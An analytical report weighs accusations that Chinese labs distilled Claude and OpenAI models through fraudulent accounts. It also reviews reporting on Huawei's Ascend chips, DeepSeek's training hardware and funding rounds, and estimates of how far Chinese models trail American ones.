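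Anthropic made its accusation on February 23. In The Verge, Roth (2026) credited the Journal with reporting it earlier. The Journal reported in its opening, which GigaLaw's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Companies of Siphoning Info from Claude* reprints, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had set up more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and prompted Claude more than 16 million times.

Those totals are split very unevenly among the companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a minimum for each company, from which the shares can be calculated.

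| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 0.9% |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | 20.5% |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 78.5% |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three and the one both Anthropic and the Journal named first, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. MiniMax had about 87 times as many.

A small share can still be useful. If each of the 150,000 exchanges had produced one training example, the total would equal almost a fifth of the set DeepSeek used to train its distilled Qwen and Llama models. The actual number of examples was probably lower, because Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader and had it write "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these versions to teach its own models to steer conversations away from banned subjects.

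Anthropic's case is stronger than OpenAI's was in January 2025 because Anthropic counted the exchanges, described the tasks and said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. But it didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

Even if Anthropic's accusation is entirely correct, it doesn't establish whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to train R1. The accusation concerns Claude, not the OpenAI models that DeepSeek allegedly copied in 2024, and Anthropic's post doesn't give dates for DeepSeek's exchanges or name the model DeepSeek was training. The accusation makes it more believable that DeepSeek would distill a competitor's model, but proving that it did so for R1 would require matching OpenAI's logs with DeepSeek's training data.

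More accusations followed, many of them against other companies:

- In June, the Journal reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of a "brazen" campaign to gain access to Claude, according to a summary in The Wire China (2026). Anthropic had made the claim in a letter to two senators, as Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports.
- In July, a White House official said Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). Moonshot rejected this, as eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained* notes.
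- In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models, as Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reported. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot that month, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.
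- In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed reports that both companies had trained newer models on output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

By then Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of distillation. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

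### What Chinese researchers wrote themselves

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. The documents are useful because many of the authors were describing their own work and had no reason to invent a dependence on American models, and because anyone can check the papers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a republished Reuters story, gives several examples. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers said they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A third paper, from February 2026, involved the food-delivery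 company Meituan.

The Shanghai paper shows that a Chinese team had turned o1's answers into training data within about two months of the model's preview, even though OpenAI was hiding its full reasoning. So DeepSeek could have done the same for R1. None of the three papers shows that it did, and a review of public documents would be unlikely to reveal such work if a company wanted to keep it quiet.

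The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models but doubts that this is the main reason they keep up.

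### What the accusers stood to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for models that compete with ones DeepSeek gives away. American companies can more easily justify spending billions on research if investors believe that DeepSeek depends on American models. The accusation also helps Anthropic argue for export controls in Washington. In its post, Anthropic said that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. If slow Chinese progress shows that the controls work and fast progress shows that Chinese labs are copying, it is hard to see what would count against the controls. The post doesn't measure how much Claude's answers improved any Chinese model.

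OpenAI's interests are more mixed. In a 2025 policy submission to the White House science office, OpenAI presented American AI as a democratic alternative to systems built by the Chinese Communist Party. But in July 2026, during the argument over Moonshot, it signed an open letter with Amazon, Google and Microsoft supporting open AI models, according to MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026).

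Many people thought the complaint was hypocritical. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* argued that OpenAI had built its own models on other people's work, largely without permission. Anthropic's similar complaint drew the same response in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

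American companies distill competitors' models too. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese ones. This gives people less reason to sympathize with the accusers, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms.

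The Journal's parent company, News Corp, also had a stake in the dispute, because it had agreed in May 2024 to license its publications' current and archived articles to OpenAI. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* lists the Journal first among those publications. The companies wouldn't discuss the price, but the Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Newsday. The New York Times had sued OpenAI instead, according to Axios' *News Corp. strikes content licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024).

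A blog's copy of the Journal's January 2025 article doesn't mention the deal, but the Journal may have disclosed it, since disclosure notes can easily get lost when someone reposts an article. The article is hardly flattering to OpenAI, since much of it is about whether the company's spending still makes sense. But it says that leading models learn from "huge amounts of raw data" without mentioning that publishers and authors were fighting OpenAI in court over where some of that data came from.

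## Unnamed sources on Huawei's chips, access to Nvidia and DeepSeek's funding

Much of the Journal's reporting on Chinese AI chips and DeepSeek's plans comes from "people familiar with the matter." Readers can gather from the phrase that people with inside knowledge talked to a reporter, but not where those people work, whether they saw documents, or what they hoped to gain. A matching account in a second newspaper is weaker confirmation than it seems, since both papers may have talked to the same people. Readers can still check such a report later if it includes a date, a price, a product name or another detail that events could contradict.

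### Huawei's Ascend chips

In August 2024 the Journal reported that Huawei, the Chinese technology company that Washington has targeted since 2019, was preparing an AI chip called the Ascend 910C. Huawei had told potential customers that the chip was comparable to Nvidia's H100 and hoped to ship it as early as October. Large shipments began only in the spring of 2025. The comparison was generous, since SemiAnalysis puts the 910C's maximum at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly four-fifths of the H100's.

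The next report, in April 2025, was about a stronger chip, the 910D. According to Lim, in *China’s Huawei encroaches further on Nvidia’s turf*, Huawei expected the first samples as early as late May and hoped the chip would beat the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. The Journal's sources said the 910D would combine several silicon dies in one package and be less power-efficient than the H100.

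A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Chip-making machines can print a die only up to a certain size, and a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. A designer who wants more computing power can instead connect several dies. Two dies do up to twice the work of one, but they also use about twice the electricity, plus some for the link between them, so joining dies makes a chip faster but not more efficient. Efficiency depends heavily on how small the transistors are, and US rules stop Chinese manufacturers from buying the best equipment for shrinking them. Nvidia also joins dies, but the dies it uses are better.

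Little was heard of the 910D after that. In September 2025 Huawei published a roadmap that went from the 910C straight to the Ascend 950. Huawei may have canceled the 910D, renamed it, or tested some samples and moved on. The Journal had reported only that Huawei was preparing to test the chip, so its absence from the roadmap neither confirms nor disproves the report.

Huawei doesn't seem to have met the goal of beating the H100 with a single chip. Its roadmap listed the Ascend 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, around half the H100's maximum. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to double computing power with each generation. On that schedule, the Ascend 960 would match the H100 in 2027, five years after the H100's release.

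The 950 is Huawei's main AI chip in late 2026. One version, the 950DT, has faster and larger memory for demanding inference work. Huawei planned to rent out clusters of 950s through its cloud service from September 30 in China and from November 30 elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Demand exceeds what Huawei can produce, and the company recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components.

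Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system with 384 of the 910C chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time, but used nearly four times as much electricity. Rotating chairman David Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). He didn't name the customers or say how many chips each system held.

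### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Chinese chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times, also citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site to help. DeepSeek then trained on Nvidia chips and kept Huawei's for inference.

The Journal published a similar account in January 2026. DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results inadequate, and turned to Nvidia chips for some training tasks, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*. The Decoder describes the Nvidia chips as "allegedly smuggled," which the technology news site The Information had alleged a month earlier.

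The Journal's sources were too optimistic about timing. They expected the new model within weeks, but DeepSeek released V4 in late April.

The two newspapers' accounts are believable because training is much harder on a group of chips than inference is. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, because the software must also work backward through the model to calculate how to change each parameter. The chips then have to combine their results before the next step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. For inference, a company can divide its users among many smaller groups of chips, and a failure in one group doesn't stop the rest.

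That is why the links between chips matter so much. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek calculates how fast they need to be for its newest design. Like V3, V4 is a mixture of experts, so chips constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. For each token sent to an expert, the system moves 3*h* bytes and performs 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the size of the token's internal representation and *d* is the width of the expert. That is 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 for V4-Pro, the larger version. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs a link of about 163 gigabytes per second. With a slower link, the chip will sometimes sit idle waiting for data.

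*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave V4-Pro further training on Huawei's 910C chips. At first, communication took up 52.2 percent of the chips' working time. Combining partial results accounted for 25.2 percentage points of this, passing work from one group of layers to the next for 19.2, and traffic between experts for only 7.6.

With publicly available software, the team used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power. After dividing the work differently and rewriting some of the low-level code, it reached 34.22 percent, almost three times as much from the same hardware. Much of the problem was therefore software. Huawei's customers often have to write or repair their own code, while Nvidia's start with code that engineers have improved for years.

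Inference has some of the same problems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, examines Huawei's add-on for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The add-on replaces large parts of vLLM and, depending on the version, supports only some of the features that Nvidia users get.

The Shenzhen team was adapting a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Its results show that a skilled group can do this on the 910C, but not that DeepSeek could have trained V4 from scratch on Huawei chips. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, made a similar distinction in June, reporting that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

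### What DeepSeek used for V4

V4 showed Huawei's progress with inference. Huawei's A2, A3 and 950 product lines all supported both versions of the model at launch, according to the research firm TrendForce. He Hui of the consultancy Omdia said this showed that top Chinese models could now run on Chinese hardware, according to *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips*, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

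The same story includes Huawei's statement that its chips were used for some of V4's training. This doesn't contradict the Journal's earlier report that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for only some of the work. Training also covers several kinds of work. Reinforcement learning, for example, includes inference, because the model has to generate large numbers of answers. DeepSeek could have used Huawei's chips for that inference and Nvidia's for the rest, though neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said so.

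When DeepSeek described V3's training, it named the H800 and gave the number of chips. For V4 it lists training settings such as the learning rate, but not the chips. It mentions testing a technique that overlaps communication with computation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the speedups it reports, 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use, are for inference.

The amount of computation used to train V4-Pro gives some idea of why DeepSeek would have wanted better chips. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for V3. At the same speed, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have needed more than five months, not counting failed runs or experiments.

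In November 2026 Will DePue published the most direct evidence so far in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H800. A model's parameters start out as random numbers, and training doesn't erase every trace of them. DePue looked for those traces in published models and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. For V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, DePue confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell chip.

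This is better evidence than another anonymous quotation, because other researchers can download the models and repeat the analysis. But it identifies only the chips that created the starting values. DeepSeek probably used the same kind of chip for the rest of the training, though DePue acknowledges that the fingerprint doesn't prove this. The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the chips "banned" in its headline, but the export rules limit where Nvidia can ship them, and a model's parameters don't record a location.

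The Journal's main claim has therefore held up well. DeepSeek's plans also suggest a division of labor between Huawei and Nvidia chips. It intends to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, while The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia hardware.

### Rented servers in Malaysia

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without owning them. In June 2025 the Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese AI company had taken 4.8 petabytes of data to Malaysia, where the company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips to train models. The Journal didn't name the company, so the story is not evidence about DeepSeek.

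The numbers are plausible. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company had about 2,400, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The 4.8 petabytes of data would have been far too much for text alone, since V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fill roughly 60 terabytes, about one-eightieth as much. But the Journal mentioned images and video clips, which take up much more space. Sending that much data over the internet at one gigabit per second would take more than 400 days.

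American export controls at the time restricted sales of the chips to China but did not generally prevent a Chinese company from renting them in another country. Malaysia's trade ministry did not confirm the details of the report but said it was checking whether anyone had broken local laws. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. That rule applies only to chips leaving Malaysia, so it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using servers that stayed there.

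### Travel guidance for AI leaders

The Journal's report on travel is harder to check. In February 2025 it reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though its sources described this as guidance rather than a formal ban. Officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the US might have an executive detained, as happened to Huawei's chief financial officer in Canada in 2018.

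Guidance of this kind may never appear in a public document. The Journal also reported that Liang had turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month. His absence is consistent with the story, but he rarely appears in public anyway, and the summit was outside the United States. In March The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. That makes official concern about travel more believable, but the report also relied on anonymous sources and covered only one company's staff. General guidance probably exists, but this remains unproven.

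### DeepSeek's first outside money

Reports about funding are easier to check because deals eventually leave records. In June 2026 the Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed its first outside funding round, raising more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang contributed about $3 billion of this himself, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. Other investors therefore contributed about $4.4 billion.

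Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed. They got no votes and agreed to leave the money there for five years. The exception was China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Liang remained in control of the company.

*DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026), published in The Information that week, reported the same amount and valuation as the Journal, citing two people with direct knowledge. The Journal's sources were also unnamed. DeepSeek did not respond to questions from the news agency AFP, according to Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round* (2026). The two newsrooms may have shared sources, but company-register changes that IT之家 later reported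 support the basic claim that DeepSeek took outside investment.

In August the Journal reported that DeepSeek was seeking another $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion and aimed to go public in 2027. 金融界's *DeepSeek据报寻求新一轮融筹 估值料达740亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that existing shareholders such as the battery maker CATL would invest again and that DeepSeek would let more of them invest directly. Reuters had already reported the valuation in July, citing two people, in a story The Jakarta Post carried as *DeepSeek reportedly to raise fresh capital at $74 billion valuation* (2026).

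The final round was much larger. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) cites The Information's report that nearly 30 investors put in 105.5 billion yuan. They included Tencent and SMIC, the Chinese chip manufacturer that Huawei relies on.

| 2026 | Stage | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Early talks | At least $300 million | $10 billion |
| June | First round completed | More than $7.4 billion | More than $50 billion |
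| August | Talks on second round | $7.4 billion | $74 billion |
| October | Second round completed | About $15.8 billion | About $92 billion |

The August report described talks, which can change, so the larger final sum doesn't mean the Journal's sources were wrong at the time. But the $7.4 billion figure would have been off by half as a forecast.

The Journal's August article also put DeepSeek's annual recurring revenue at $500 million. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's revenue had reached only about $70 million by July. Both figures can be right, because companies often calculate recurring revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. The $500 million is best understood as a pace DeepSeek had only just reached. It works out to about $42 million a month. If DeepSeek earned that much in July, it earned about $28 million in the previous six months combined,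 or less than $5 million a month. Such a jump is possible after a popular new model, but it is steep enough that the sources may have been counting different things.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from about three to seven months. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tests. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

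The choice of test explains part of the difference. Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combine many benchmarks, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. A lab can be close behind in mathematics and much further behind in finding software flaws.

The date of an estimate also matters. A gap in months usually means the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. If an American model first scored 60 in September and the best Chinese model scores 60 in December, the gap is three months. It will be four months in January unless a better Chinese model comes out, which can shrink the gap overnight. Epoch AI's estimate was seven weeks older than Raschka's, and Chinese labs release new models often.

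These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese AI as a whole, although the best of them are Chinese.

A company can stay three months behind for years, so a gap of a few months doesn't mean Chinese labs are about to take the lead. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team gave Chinese labs at most a one-in-five chance of passing OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years, according to The Decoder. Other leading Chinese researchers there said they could not keep pace with American companies without better hardware.
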